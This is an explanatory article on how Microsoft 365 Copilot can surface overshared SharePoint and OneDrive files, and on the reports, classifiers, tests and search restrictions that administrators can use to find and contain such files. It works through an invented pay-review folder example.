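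Nested groups come mostly from IT departments following Microsoft's recommendations. Employees change teams often, and the SharePoint overview calls keeping individual names up to date on each file "time-consuming and error-prone". So administrators grant access to a group and put other groups inside it. Even an ordinary team site has a Microsoft 365 group inside its Members group. As a result, a single line on a permissions page might represent forty people or four thousand. The site owner sees the group's name, but whoever maintains the group may not know which sites rely on it. If an administrator later adds the whole sales division to a group called "Planning", every salesperson can ask Copilot about the planning team's files. Microsoft's permission reports have to expand the groups and remove duplicates to count how many people have access.

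When someone moves to a new role, they usually keep their old access for a while so they can help with the handover. Petri says IT then gets the next helpdesk ticket and loses track. A payroll clerk who moved to marketing could still get payroll figures from Copilot two years later. Scans that count files open to all staff miss this leftover access because it involves only a few people per file. It may still matter more than one would expect from so few people, because a former payroll clerk knows what to ask for.

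Self-service site creation can leave sites without owners. Employees can create sites by default, and Microsoft's *Plan sharing and collaboration options in SharePoint and OneDrive* recommends keeping that setting and using expiry policies to deal with unused sites. If the creator leaves the company and nobody takes over, the site keeps its files and permissions. Nobody new gains access, but there is no owner to notice an old permission that gives all staff access, or to say whether the reorganisation plan in the library is the final version or an abandoned draft. Copilot can use the plan in its answers in both cases.

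Unlike the other items on Microsoft's list, a missing label doesn't itself give anyone access, but it removes a check on careless choices. In Microsoft's example, an administrator sets a rule that confidential groups must be private, so an employee who labels a new site "confidential" cannot make it public. If she skips the label, nothing stops her from making the site public. Employees skip labels because a file works just as well without one.

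### An invented example: the pay-review folder

Suppose a firm has 5,000 staff and a private HR site with 12 members. Two years ago an HR officer ran a workshop on a new pay-review process. The list of participants kept changing, so she shared a folder called "Pay review" with "everyone except external users". It held some slides and a blank form, which the whole company could see without harm.

The folder was still there after the workshop. The following spring, a colleague on the HR team saved the real pay review in it because it had the right name. The review was a spreadsheet of names, salaries and proposed rises.

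| Level | Permissions | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| HR site | The site's own groups | 12 people |
| Document library | Inherited from the site | 12 people |
| "Pay review" folder | Its own list: the site's groups, plus "everyone except external users" | 5,000 people |
| Pay spreadsheet | Inherited from the folder | 5,000 people |

The site is private, and its membership page correctly shows 12 people. The library inherits the site's permissions. When the officer shared the folder, SharePoint stopped it from inheriting the library's permissions, copied the site's groups onto it and added the all-staff group. All 5,000 employees could then read the folder. When the colleague later saved the spreadsheet there, it inherited the folder's permissions, so all employees could read it although the colleague hadn't shared it with anyone.

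Any of the 5,000 people with access can now ask Copilot how pay rises work this year and may get an answer based on the spreadsheet. Security trimming doesn't filter it out, because they all have permission to open it.

Suppose the head of HR hears a rumour and checks. The site is labelled "private", and she recognises all 12 names. She removes one person who has moved to another department, but that person can still open the folder, as can everyone else. She can't remove the all-staff group from the site because it isn't listed there. Sharing the spreadsheet again with only the two directors who need it doesn't remove anyone else's access. The only clue is a notice about unique permissions on the library's permissions page. If she follows it to the folder, she can end the exposure by removing the all-staff group there.

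The problem would have been much smaller if, two years earlier, the officer had emailed a company-wide link to forty participants by name. Those forty, and anyone who opened a forwarded copy of the link, could have found the folder through Copilot, and later the spreadsheet. This would still have leaked everyone's salary to forty people, but the remaining staff would have had to come across the link before they could find the file.

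### Whose fault is it?

Petri blames poor data management, arguing that IT departments knew their permissions were a mess but nobody scheduled time to fix them before switching Copilot on. Much of this is fair. The HR team put salaries in a workshop folder without any vendor telling it to, and no default setting can detect that a payroll clerk has moved to marketing. Customers could also have changed some of the defaults easily. In 2024, Office 365 for IT Pros published a one-line command that makes links to named people the default for an entire tenant.

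Still, some oversharing is hard to blame on customers' poor housekeeping, because they did not choose the default settings. Microsoft acknowledges in its guide to preparing for Copilot that SharePoint's sharing settings are at their most permissive by default. Some of those settings concern people outside the organisation and have little bearing on what Copilot shows to staff. But Microsoft (2024) also reported complaints from customers who realised only after clicking "Send" that the default link was broader than they had intended.

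Default sharing settings matter even if few people get them wrong, because so many people share files. Rice (2025), in *A glimpse into the future of file sharing in Microsoft 365*, reports that more than 1.2 billion people use the Share dialog each month. If one in a thousand of them accepted too broad a setting once a month, 1.2 million items would be overshared every month.

Microsoft has a reasonable argument for openness. Its guidance on file collaboration warns that if sharing is too restricted or too difficult, users will find ways to share outside the organisation's policies. An HR officer who can't share a folder may well send the spreadsheet to a personal email account. But the argument was stronger when an overshared file was likely to sit unread. Microsoft recommended easy sharing for years and then sold an assistant that made the shared files easy to search, so it bears some responsibility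 for the combined effect, even if each decision made sense separately.

The case against the default settings is weaker because its best evidence concerns sharing links, which expose files to Copilot more slowly. For the whole staff to be able to find a file at once, somebody generally has to make a site public or share the file with the all-staff group. But Microsoft supplied that group and listed it in the same box as colleagues' names. Syskit reports that sharing with the group became such a problem that Microsoft switched it off by default for new tenants. Microsoft's new sharing design, which began rolling out in October 2026, also starts with a link that works only for people the user has added. These changes would make little sense if customers' carelessness were the only cause.

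The problem is also nearly universal, which counts against the view that it is a matter of housekeeping. Varonis's figure of 90 percent of organisations may be too high, but when almost every customer has the same problem, the product probably contributes to it. Customers also lacked some of the tools to fix it. Microsoft did not announce a new report on permissions already granted to the all-staff group until August 2026, almost three years after it released Copilot to businesses.

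Product design therefore seems more to blame than customers for creating broad access grants, but customers seem more to blame for leaving them in place. The better defaults won't solve the problem alone, because old sharing links still work and a folder that someone opened to all staff in 2019 stays open until someone closes it.

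## Finding overshared documents and deciding which matter most

Someone has to notice that a folder like the invented firm's "Pay review" is open before anyone can close it, and no IT department can check a few million files by hand. Microsoft offers two sets of tools that help. SharePoint Advanced Management reports on permissions, including which sites are open and how widely. Microsoft Purview, a suite for classifying, protecting and auditing data, also examines content and can show which sites hold files that look sensitive. The administrator needs both kinds of information to find files that are both sensitive and open to too many people, such as an unlocked pay file.

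Starting with permissions makes sense, partly because of the price. Once a company assigns a Copilot licence to at least one employee, its SharePoint administrators get the permission tools they need for the rollout, whereas the Purview assessments typically require Microsoft's more expensive E5 licences.

### Which sites are open, and to how many people

The quickest way to start is to run the content management assessment, which an administrator can do with one click. Microsoft lists five reports in the assessment, which identify sites with no activity for 180 days, sites with one owner or none, sites with broken inheritance, content shared with "everyone except external users", and content shared through overly permissive links. The assessment covers every site in the tenant, takes between two hours and three days, and changes nothing without the administrator's consent.

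In a large tenant the resulting list will be long, because permission inheritance breaks whenever an employee shares a single file. Combinations of findings are more useful for deciding which documents matter most. For example, if a site has been inactive for six months, has no owner and contains something open to all staff, probably nobody will close it unless prompted.

The permission state report, which the admin centre now calls "site permissions for your organization", counts everyone who can open anything on each site, whether they have access to the site itself or only a single file. If a project group of 40 and a sales group of 300 have access to a site, and 25 people belong to both, the report counts those 25 once and gives 315. Minasyan describes this as "the true number of users with access".

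That description is wrong for the widest kind of oversharing. According to Microsoft's *Get your organization's site permissions baseline with the snapshot report*, neither a sharing link nor a grant to "everyone except external users" automatically raises the user count. Microsoft calls these "potential exposure", which becomes actual when people use the access. This is reasonable for company-wide links, which take effect in Copilot for one person at a time, but misleading for grants to "everyone except external users", which take effect for all staff at once. The invented firm's HR site could therefore appear in the report with 12 users while 5,000 people can read the pay spreadsheet.

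The same report has a separate column that counts the permissions each site has granted to the all-staff group. For the HR site, it would show at least one. But the administrator won't see this on the screen, which displays only the 100 sites with the most users. She has to download the full file, which covers up to a million sites, and sort it by that column. Private sites with a count above zero are worth checking first, because somebody has given all staff access to something there, and the site's members may not know.

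The column counts permissions, and one permission on a folder can expose a single form or ten thousand files. Until August 2026, these reports listed only the sites. Microsoft's *New report on Everyone except external users* (2026) announced a report that lists the individual files and items open through the all-staff groups in SharePoint and OneDrive. This report is probably the most useful one for a company looking for pay files.

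Two other reports cover recent activity. One shows where employees have created the most new sharing links. The other, described in Microsoft's *Monitor 'Everyone except external users' (EEEU) sharing with the EEEU activity report*, does the same for sharing with the all-staff group. Both cover only the last 28 days, so neither would show a folder that an HR officer shared too widely two years ago. Microsoft recommends running the permission report quarterly and the activity reports monthly, but running the activity reports every four weeks avoids missing up to three days in longer months.

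None of these rankings will identify the payroll clerk who moved to marketing, but another report lists every site a named user can open, in whole or in part. Microsoft notes that this includes access through groups. A company could run the report for everyone who has moved from HR, finance or payroll to another department in the past few years.

### What a scan of the busiest sites misses

Purview's data risk assessments also cover what files contain. A default assessment runs every week on the 100 most used SharePoint sites, and the first results take four days. For each site, it lists the number of items, how many it has scanned, how many contain sensitive information, how many people have used them and how widely they are shared. Microsoft treats unlabelled sensitive files and a large number of unscanned files as warning signs.

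Covering only the busiest sites is a serious weakness when the aim is to find overshared documents. In a tenant with 20,000 sites, the default assessment covers 0.5% of them. An HR site with 12 members will rarely be among the busiest, and a forgotten one never will, yet Copilot can retrieve an open salary list from a site that nobody has visited since 2021. There is a case for starting with busy sites, since they hold much of the material that people use every day, but someone is also more likely to have already noticed an open salary list there.

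Administrators can get round this with custom assessments, for which they choose the sites and users. The obvious sites to include are those of HR, finance, legal and the executive offices, and every private site where the permission report shows an all-staff grant. The results appear after about 48 hours and do not update. Microsoft's *Use cases and best practices, how to operationalize both* calls the assessments "a posture snapshot, not a live feed". Each assessment expires after 30 days, and the administrator then has to duplicate it and run it again.

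Since March 2026, administrators have also been able to set up a custom assessment to examine individual files, but this scan would miss the spreadsheet in the pay-review folder. According to Microsoft, the scan marks a file as potentially overshared if it has a sharing link for external or anonymous users, and the pay spreadsheet has no sharing links. An administrator who scanned the HR site would not see the spreadsheet in the "Potentially overshared items" tab, and could easily conclude that nothing on the site was overshared.

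The file-level scan takes at most ten sites at a time. All the assessments stop at 200,000 items per location, and the file counts may be inaccurate above 100,000. That could matter to a company that moved an entire old file server into one site. According to the documentation, file-level scanning also excludes OneDrive, although Topedia's *Running a Custom Data Risk Assessment for SharePoint and OneDrive files* (2026) reports a run that included OneDrive items. Administrators should check this in their own tenant, because a manager may well draft a reorganisation in OneDrive before moving it elsewhere.

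### How the tools recognise a sensitive file

When Purview reports that a site contains 40 sensitive files, it means that 40 files matched something, usually a pattern that Microsoft calls a sensitive information type. Microsoft's *Learn about sensitive information types* uses US Social Security numbers as an example. The software looks for nine digits, then for supporting evidence within 250 characters, such as a name or a date of birth. The more evidence it finds, the higher its confidence that the digits are a Social Security number.

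The administrator chooses how much confidence to require. A higher threshold produces fewer false alarms but misses more real cases. Microsoft moved towards fewer alarms in February 2026, when it tightened the distance rules in its built-in patterns and warned that some customers might see fewer detections as a result.

Patterns work best when the information has a rigid and distinctive form. *Security Document Classification with a Fine-Tuned Local Large Language Model* (2026) reports that tools that search for passwords and access keys become less reliable in ordinary prose, because the same string may appear in an example or a manual. Personnel data has a similar problem. Australian public servants' employee numbers, for example, are just eight digits, and Microsoft expects a search for them to produce many false positives. A company can avoid many of these by giving Purview a table of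 its real employee numbers to match exactly, but that finds only files that contain those numbers.

A reorganisation plan may contain no such number. It might say that the Leeds support team will merge with Manchester in April and that 14 roles will go, which has no fixed format to search for. The administrator could search for words such as "redundancy" and "headcount", but she would also find the published redundancy policy and the slides from a management course. She would miss a plan whose author wrote only about a "new operating model". The project's code name would be a much better search term, if the planners are willing to tell IT what it is.

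Trained classifiers are meant for documents like this. They learn from hundreds of examples to identify what kind of document a file is, rather than looking for particular elements in it. Microsoft's many ready-made classifiers include ones for human resources, disciplinary action, pay statements, employment agreements, business plans and merger files. None is specifically for redundancies or reorganisations, but the human resources classifier covers termination, and a preview classifier called "business context" covers organisational structure. One of them might therefore recognise the Leeds plan.

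These classifiers have documented limits. They all work only in English, and none works on encrypted files. The disciplinary classifier covers documents and emails but not spreadsheets, so it would miss an HR department's log of warnings kept in Excel. "Business context" doesn't cover spreadsheets either, though restructuring plans are often kept in them. Microsoft warns customers not to rely on the classifiers alone for detection.

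A company can train its own classifier on past reorganisation plans if they are in English and it has enough of them. If the classifier performs badly after it is published, the company has to delete it and start again with more examples, because Microsoft doesn't support retraining. Many companies will not have hundreds of old reorganisation plans, and those that do may not want to gather them all in one place.

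Microsoft's descriptions of the classifiers give no error rates, so outside research is the only guide to how well such methods work on documents from new sources. In *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, Larson and Leach (2026) examined a standard collection of 400,000 scanned documents from lawsuits against tobacco companies. When models trained on it classified documents from elsewhere, those that used the text lost 3 to 4 percentage points of accuracy, while those that used only the image of the page lost at least 14. The smaller loss is more relevant here because office files contain text. It suggests that a classifier trained on other companies' HR files should still be useful, though somewhat less accurate than in its maker's own tests.

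Software finds it harder to tell similar documents apart than to sort them into broad categories. *Security Document Classification with a Fine-Tuned Local Large Language Model* reports that a general language model, without special training, put 86.3 percent of security documents in the right broad category but only 19.0 percent in the right subcategory, out of 51. If the same is true of HR documents, software may be quite good at recognising them as a group but much worse at telling a redundancy list from a recruitment plan.

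Sensitivity labels are the third method. A label such as "Confidential" can record something that no software could work out from the text, such as the fact that the board has not yet approved a plan. Microsoft has a report that lists the sites containing files with a given label, and a "Confidential" file on a public site is a strong sign of oversharing. But the report doesn't cover unlabelled files, and an employee who carelessly saves a pay review in an open folder may also have forgotten to label it.

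People also disagree about what is sensitive. *RedactionBench* (Brynjólfsson, Jayakrishnan and colleagues, 2026) asked 85 people to black out sensitive passages in documents. Their choices matched the researchers' own in 89.4 percent of cases where the text was plainly sensitive, but in only 47.7 percent where it depended on context. Blacking out passages is a different task from labelling whole files, but context matters for files too. It matters more for a reorganisation plan than for most documents, because the plan is secret only until it is posted on the intranet.

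A further problem with all three methods is that Purview may never have examined the file. Its continuous classification acts only when somebody creates, opens or edits a file. Office 365 for IT Pros' *New PAYG Service to Classify Historical SharePoint Data* (2025) calls the rest "cold files". Microsoft now offers a separate scan for them, which costs extra even for customers with E5 licences. Microsoft's *On-demand classification (preview)* explains that this scan selects files created or modified in the last year unless the administrator changes the dates, so the default omits files that have gone unchanged for longer. The tool gives an estimate first, which lets the administrator see how much a wider range would cost.

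A site may show no sensitive files in the report only because nobody has scanned it. The report lists the number of unscanned items beside the number of sensitive ones, and an administrator should check the unscanned number first.

### Asking as an ordinary employee

The reports show what staff could find, but an administrator can check what Copilot actually gives them by signing in as an ordinary employee and asking it questions. This needs written authorisation, preferably from HR and whoever is responsible for data protection as well as from IT, because the tester may see colleagues' salaries. The security team should also be told beforehand, since it ought to notice an unfamiliar account asking about redundancies.

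The tester should use an account created for the test, because a real employee's account would bring that person's mailbox and chats into the answers. The test account needs a Copilot licence and the same group memberships as an ordinary employee, such as a new starter in customer support. It must not have an administrator role, or the results will show what IT can read.

The questions should resemble what employees would ask anyway. The tester might begin with "How are pay rises being decided this year?", "Is my team changing next year?" and "What happened in recent disciplinary cases?" The tester can then make more specific requests, such as for a list of salaries in the sales department or any document about job cuts in Leeds. If the company works in several languages, the test should too. For each answer, the tester records the question and the cited files and checks whether the account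 can open them. The citations matter more than the answer's wording, since Copilot might produce a plausible paragraph about pay rises from general knowledge or the published pay policy. If a cited file is plainly confidential, the tester can note its location and close it without reading on.

Two harmless test files make the results much easier to interpret. Each describes a different invented bonus scheme, one open to all staff and the other only to HR. Copilot should find only the first. If it finds neither, the index may not be up to date, so the absence of real pay files from the answers doesn't show that they are protected. Office 365 for IT Pros similarly tested sharing links with a document about an imaginary camera.

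If the account can open even one pay file that the assistant cites, that file is open to someone who shouldn't have it, and probably to everyone with the same memberships.

A clean result proves much less. It shows only that one set of questions, asked from one account on one day, did not bring up a confidential file. Copilot bases an answer on a handful of passages, so it can miss an open salary list when five documents about pay policy rank higher. An ordinary SharePoint search from the same account also helps, because it returns a longer list of results.

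A new account can also miss files that the assistant would show a real employee. It has no colleagues to influence the ranking, and nobody has ever sent it a company-wide link, so files open only through such links will not appear. The test works well for access that every employee has from the first day, through public sites and the all-staff group, which is where the widest exposures are. To find narrower ones, the company can repeat the test with accounts that copy the memberships of other departments. It can then compare the answers with the report of every site each account can open, since the report doesn't depend on anyone thinking of the right question.

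A clean result can also mean that IT has hidden a site from Copilot. The files may still be as open as before to anyone who has the address.

### Ranking what turns up

In most companies these methods will produce more findings than anyone can fix in a month, so someone has to rank them. A simple way is to multiply the number of files in each finding by the number of people who can read them but shouldn't.

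A person has to provide the number of intended readers, because no report can show it. The head of HR will know it at once for pay files, but finding it for contracts may take several conversations.

Suppose the firm with 5,000 staff has found three groups of documents. The harm weights in the table, on a scale from 1 to 10, are invented too.

| Documents | Files | Can read each | Should read each | Unintended pairs | Harm weight | Weighted score |
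|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay files | 3 | 5,000 | 12 | 3 × 4,988 = 14,964 | 10 | 149,640 |
| Supplier contracts | 400 | 60 | 25 | 400 × 35 = 14,000 | 2 | 28,000 |
| Staff handbook | 1 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 1 × 0 = 0 | 1 | 0 |

As many people can open the handbook as can open the pay files, so a list sorted by audience size would put them level at the top. Subtracting the intended readers from each count moves the handbook down the list, because it is meant to be widely read.

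Without the weights, the pay files and the contracts come out almost equal. If the firm found another 28 contracts in the same library, the contracts would move ahead, with 14,980 pairs. The order shouldn't depend on that. It is a minor embarrassment if 35 colleagues can look up what the firm pays for cleaning. If the whole staff can look up each other's salaries, closing the folder won't undo the harm, because people will remember what they read.

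The weights are a matter of judgement, but here they don't need to be precise. The pay files still rank first unless the firm considers an exposed contract at least 7 percent more harmful than an exposed pay file. That might be true of a contract for a secret acquisition, which the firm should then list separately.

Multiplication works less well for small audiences. A single redundancy plan meant for 5 people but open to 60 has 55 unintended pairs, so even with the highest weight it scores only 550, far below the contracts. But any one of those 55 people could tell the whole company, so most of the harm comes when the first unintended person reads it, and harm doesn't grow in proportion to the number of readers. It is safer to put redundancy plans, pay files, and disciplinary and health records in a top group whatever their score, and to use the scores to rank documents within each group.

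The count is also misleading because a spreadsheet with 5,000 salaries counts as one file, the same as a letter about one person's pay rise. If a file is open only through a company-wide link, the number of people who have used the link is a better guide to what Copilot can reveal today than the number who could use it.

Microsoft advises administrators to consider how sensitive the content is, how much of it there is, and how much a fix would disrupt people's work. Limiting disruption is another reason to start with the pay files. If they are all in the "Pay review" folder, an administrator can remove the all-staff group from it in a few minutes, and the 12 people who need the files will keep their access. Some of the 35 extra readers of the contracts may need them, so the firm should ask the site's owner before removing anyone's access.

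## Launching while permissions are still under review

An administrator can restrict access to the invented firm's "Pay review" folder in minutes. Reviewing the rest of the ranked list takes longer because someone has to ask each site's owner who needs its files, which can take months in a large company. Meanwhile, the company can delay Copilot, give it to a few people, or launch it widely with the doubtful sites hidden from it.

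### The case for waiting

Many overshared files go unread because finding them takes effort. Copilot removes that effort, and mistakes made after it is switched on are hard to undo. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Restricting Access is The Most Important Step* (2026) warns that a company will struggle to regain its staff's confidence in AI tools after a leak through Copilot. Many of the IT leaders in Gartner's survey had delayed launching because they were worried about oversharing.

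But during a delay, the pay spreadsheet stays open to all 5,000 employees, who can still find it with an ordinary SharePoint search. Waiting helps only if someone uses the time to fix permissions, and Syskit's survey suggests that many organisations deploy without a thorough review. The review also has no natural end, because employees create new exceptions whenever they share a file. An organisation that waits for clean permissions may therefore never launch.

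Companies had a stronger case for a long delay in Copilot's early days. Redmond (2026), in *Microsoft Copilot Implementation To Dos in Late 2026*, describes permissions when Copilot was announced in March 2023 as "an unmanaged jungle" but considers the technical landscape very different now. A company that paused in 2024 because it couldn't see or hide its overshared sites now has less reason to wait. A delay of a few weeks is still sensible if the company has a short list of overshared sites and someone is working through it.

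### What a pilot limits

Microsoft 365 for IT Pros recommends assigning a small number of licences first, since only real use can show whether the other precautions work. A pilot also limits how many people might come across a confidential file, and the company can choose people who will report what they find.

A small pilot doesn't reduce the files each participant can find, because that still depends on each user's permissions. If all 5,000 employees can open the pay spreadsheet, so can each of the 50 people in the pilot, and any one of them could tell other staff what is in it.

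A small pilot is also a poor test for leaks. Suppose that in any week each Copilot user has a 1 in 1,000 chance of asking something that brings up the spreadsheet (the figure is invented). Over four weeks, 50 users have an 82 percent chance of never seeing it:

0.999^(50 × 4) ≈ 0.82

The company would probably conclude that all was well. It then gives Copilot to all 5,000 employees, and the chance that at least one of them sees the spreadsheet in the first week is over 99 percent:

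1 − 0.999^5,000 ≈ 0.993

A pilot is even less informative if its users are senior managers, because they are allowed to see many of the files that a salesperson shouldn't. Deliberately asking the assistant for sensitive information from an ordinary employee's account is a much better test for leaks than waiting for 50 people to find one by accident.

### Microsoft's two blueprints

Microsoft's first blueprint for dealing with oversharing, published in December 2024, limited what pilot users could find. Its three phases were pilot, deploy and operate. According to alexpozin, the pilot gave Copilot to a small group and restricted it to low-risk content. The pilot was optional, and Microsoft thought many organisations might skip it. In the deploy phase, an organisation extended Copilot to everyone while finding overshared sites and protecting sensitive data. In the operate phase, it continued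 and automated the checks.

*Foundational oversharing protection for Microsoft 365 E3 customers* (Stout, 2025) puts the pilot at two to four days, deployment at two to four weeks, and operation at a month or more. During the pilot, an administrator exports a list of the 100 most visited sites, compares it with reports on permissions and sensitive content, and selects up to 100 low-risk sites for Copilot. Checking 100 sites in two to four days means judging 25 to 50 a day, which may leave enough time to read the reports but hardly enough to get an answer from every site owner.

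The 2026 successor, which Ke and Minasyan presented in April, also has three parts: remediate oversharing, set up guardrails, and meet regulations. In the first part, the company finds its high-risk sites, hides them from Copilot, corrects their permissions and then makes them available again. The guardrails are mostly defaults for new sites and files, such as requiring a sensitivity label when an employee creates a site. To meet regulations, the company checks its compliance with AI laws, decides how long to keep records of Copilot use, and removes outdated content.

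The main change is that the new version is organized around fixing oversharing rather than the stages of a launch. It has no pilot phase, and the accompanying guide is for both companies preparing for Copilot and those that already have it. This makes sense now that, according to Redmond, Microsoft has sold more than 30 million Copilot licences. But the new version gives companies that haven't launched less help deciding who should get Copilot first.

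The method of hiding sites has changed too. Under the old blueprint, a company could use Restricted SharePoint Search during the pilot, then turned it off in the deploy phase. The new blueprint uses Restricted Content Discovery instead, along with rules that stop Copilot from using individual sensitive files. It also says administrators should confirm from audit records that Copilot has stopped showing the restricted content. They need to check because Restricted Content Discovery can take more than a week to work on a very large site, even though the slides say exposure falls "immediately, even before full cleanup".

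### Restricted SharePoint Search

Restricted SharePoint Search is a single setting for the whole tenant. Microsoft released it in 2024 for customers who wanted more time to put their data in order. In *Introducing Restricted SharePoint Search*, TJ_Devine (2024) described it as a way to "maintain momentum" with a Copilot deployment in the meantime.

An administrator lists up to 100 allowed sites and turns the setting on. Within an hour, organisation-wide search and Copilot leave out all other sites, with some exceptions for each user's own and recent material. The setting doesn't change anyone's permissions, so employees still can't find anything on a listed site unless they have permission to open it.

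Microsoft's *Restricted SharePoint Search* describes a marketing specialist at a fictional company, Alex Wilber, who asks Copilot about budgeting. The answer includes information from a budgeting site whose owner never set proper permissions because hardly anyone knew the site existed. After the administrator turns on the restriction and leaves that site off the list of allowed sites, Copilot no longer uses information from it to answer the same question.

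The list can cover more than 100 sites despite the limit, because a listed site can be a hub, which connects a group of related sites. Listing a hub includes all its associated sites, so in Microsoft's example an HR hub and its eight associated sites count as one. This saves places on the list, but an administrator who adds the HR hub to make the leave policy searchable may also make an overshared pay site searchable.

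Several kinds of content stay findable whether or not their site is on the list:

- the user's OneDrive files, emails, chats and calendars
- files from SharePoint sites the user visits frequently
- files that colleagues have shared directly with the user
- files the user has viewed, edited or created

The last three exceptions together cover only the most recent 2,000 items. Copilot would be of little use for everyday work without these exceptions, but they also let it reach overshared files. An employee who opened the pay spreadsheet last month could still get it from Copilot. Microsoft's documentation doesn't specify whether a folder shared with the all-staff group counts as "shared directly" with each employee. If it does, everyone could still find the "Pay review" folder.

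One passage in the documentation lists "sites that users already have permissions to" among the content that remains searchable. The example of Alex and the budgeting site shows that Microsoft can't have meant this literally. If it were literally true, the restriction would have no effect, since security trimming already limits everyone to such sites.

The setting also affects people who don't have Copilot. If the invented firm bought 50 licences and turned on the restriction, company-wide search would change for all 5,000 employees. A warehouse manager might no longer find a safety manual stored on an unlisted site that way, although searches from within the site would work as before. Copilot users see a banner saying that an administrator has restricted Copilot's sources, but Microsoft did not describe one for ordinary search.

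The most obvious criticism is that 100 sites is very few. Every Microsoft 365 group and every team in Teams has its own SharePoint site, and Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Announces Restricted SharePoint Search* notes that even its author's small tenant had more than 400. Unless some of the listed sites were hubs, the restriction would exclude three-quarters of that tenant's sites. The article also criticizes Microsoft for never defining "frequently visited", which left administrators unable to predict what a given user would still find.

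Choosing the 100 sites is also difficult. Microsoft's *Curate the allowed list for Restricted SharePoint Search* recommends starting with sites already known to be safe and with the most active and most shared ones, then reviewing their permissions. It suggests that the sites with the most new anonymous links "might be great candidates". Such sites are probably popular, but the links are also a sign of loose sharing, so an administrator in a hurry could approve the sites that most need fixing.

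A company launching Copilot now can't choose this setting. Microsoft announced in *Retirement of Restricted SharePoint Search* (18 June 2026) that it would block new use from 31 July 2026 and end the restriction for everyone on 31 January 2027, with no extensions. Tenants that still rely on it have less than two months left. Microsoft will not convert their settings, and content they have hidden may become findable again if they do nothing.

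### Restricted Content Discovery

Restricted Content Discovery, generally available since May 2025, lets an administrator hide chosen sites. The administrator turns it on for a site in the SharePoint admin center or with a command. SharePoint then has to update the search index for every file on the site, adding a flag that makes Copilot ignore it, as Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *How SharePoint Online Restricted Content Discovery Works* explains, so large sites take longer. Microsoft warns that the update could take over a week for a site with more than 500,000 items, so an administrator would need to flag such a site well before launch.

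The files stay in the index, so lawyers and investigators can still find them with eDiscovery, Microsoft's tool for searching company records in legal cases. Automatic labelling also still works.

Permissions stay the same too. Microsoft's *Restrict discovery of SharePoint sites and content* states that anyone with access can still open the files, and that the setting doesn't affect searches made from within the site or Microsoft 365's feed and recommendations. The setting also doesn't stop Copilot from summarising a document that the user already has open in Word. If a colleague sends a salesperson the address of an overshared redundancy plan, the salesperson can open it and ask for a summary, even though Copilot wouldn't have found the plan for her.

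The setting doesn't cover OneDrive, so hiding a site has no effect on files stored there. A manager may have drafted the reorganisation plan in OneDrive and shared the draft too widely, or kept a copy there after moving the plan to a restricted site.

It also hides the site's content from the people who are supposed to use it. If the invented firm flags its HR site, the 12 of its 5,000 employees who should have access can no longer ask Copilot to find last year's interview questions or compare two versions of the leave policy stored there.

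Microsoft recommends flagging sites selectively, because overuse can slow down search, SharePoint and Copilot and lead to incomplete or inaccurate answers. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros is more cautious about leaks and advises flagging any doubtful site, since the administrator can always reverse the decision. The two recommendations hardly conflict for a few dozen sites out of thousands. In the first weeks, erring towards hiding sites seems right, because a missing answer is only an inconvenience compared with a leaked salary list, which can't be taken back. However, flagging most of the tenant would create a long queue of index updates and leave Copilot with little to work from.

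Administrators can also let site administrators control the setting for their own sites. Site administrators should know what their files contain, but they can also turn the restriction off. They have to give a reason, which Microsoft's audit log records, but the site may be findable again before anyone reads the log. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros recommends training site administrators to ask before removing the restriction.

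### The change of July 2026

Until the summer of 2026, files on restricted sites could still turn up in Copilot for people who had recently viewed, edited or shared them. This exception was least helpful after a leak. If employees had found a redundancy plan through Copilot and opened it, Copilot could still use the plan to answer them after the company restricted the site.

On 14 July, in message MC1427972, Microsoft (2026) announced the end of this exception in both Copilot and Microsoft 365 search. The change applies automatically to sites that are already restricted, and also removes the Copilot button and other AI menus from them.

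On 4 August, Microsoft moved the rollout's expected completion from late July to late September. It had updated its documentation by 27 September. Asböck (2026), in *Microsoft plans to enable Copilot in SharePoint on all sites*, quotes the new wording, under which the setting covers "recently interacted files". The planned completion date has passed, but the notice doesn't confirm that every tenant has the update. An administrator can check by opening a harmless file on a restricted site and asking Copilot about it from the same account. Guides written before the summer will still describe the old exception.

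*Restricted Content Discovery Gets a Makeover* (Microsoft 365 for IT Pros) calls the exception a "corner case" and says removing it is unlikely to have a dramatic effect. That is probably true for most staff, who have never opened a file on the HR site. The HR team will notice the change more, because the exception let them use Copilot with the files they were working on.

### How the two settings compare

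| | Restricted SharePoint Search | Restricted Content Discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Sites hidden | All except up to 100 listed sites and those attached to listed hubs | Only those an administrator flags |
| New sites | Hidden until someone lists them | Findable until someone flags them |
| Recently used files | Still findable | Hidden, since the 2026 change |
| OneDrive | Still findable | Not covered |
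| Effort | Choosing and checking the listed sites | Finding every risky site |
| Useful answers lost | Most shared content, for all staff | Content of flagged sites, including for their own members |
| Time to take effect | Within an hour | Over a week for the largest sites |
| Likely failure | A careless choice of site or hub | A risky site that nobody noticed |

The most important difference is that flagging leaves sites nobody has checked available to Copilot, while an allowed list hides them. Suppose a company has 2,000 sites, 20 of them with confidential files open to all staff, and its scans find 15 of the 20. If it flags those 15, Copilot can still use the other five. An allowed list of 100 safe sites would hide all 20, except for files covered by the exceptions, but it would also hide 1,880 sites with no such problem.

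Topedia Blog's *Restricted SharePoint Search will be retired in SharePoint Online* describes the same difference for new sites. If an HR officer creates a site next month for a round of redundancies, the old setting would have covered it from the start, but under the new one somebody has to remember to flag it.

Microsoft describes Restricted Content Discovery as more granular and scalable, and it is the better tool for most companies because Copilot keeps access to much more useful material. But the retirement removes the only one of the two tools that protected companies from sites they didn't know about, which will most affect companies that have never scanned their permissions.

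They also face the most work if they still use Restricted SharePoint Search. Its list of approved sites doesn't show which of the other sites are risky, so the administrator can't just copy it into Restricted Content Discovery. She has to identify the risky sites, flag them and wait for the index to update before turning the old restriction off. Berry (2026), in *Restricted SharePoint Search Retiring Jan. 2027*, warns that the move may also require new licences. That shouldn't be a problem for a company launching Copilot, since one Copilot licence is enough for Restricted Content Discovery.

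Exclusions can also stop working when Microsoft drops support for them. Some administrators used separate commands to block SharePoint's built-in Copilot features on particular sites. According to Asböck, Microsoft planned to stop applying those settings on 1 November 2026 and mentioned this only in its documentation. Administrators who excluded sites this way should check whether the exclusions still work.

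### Why Microsoft calls them temporary

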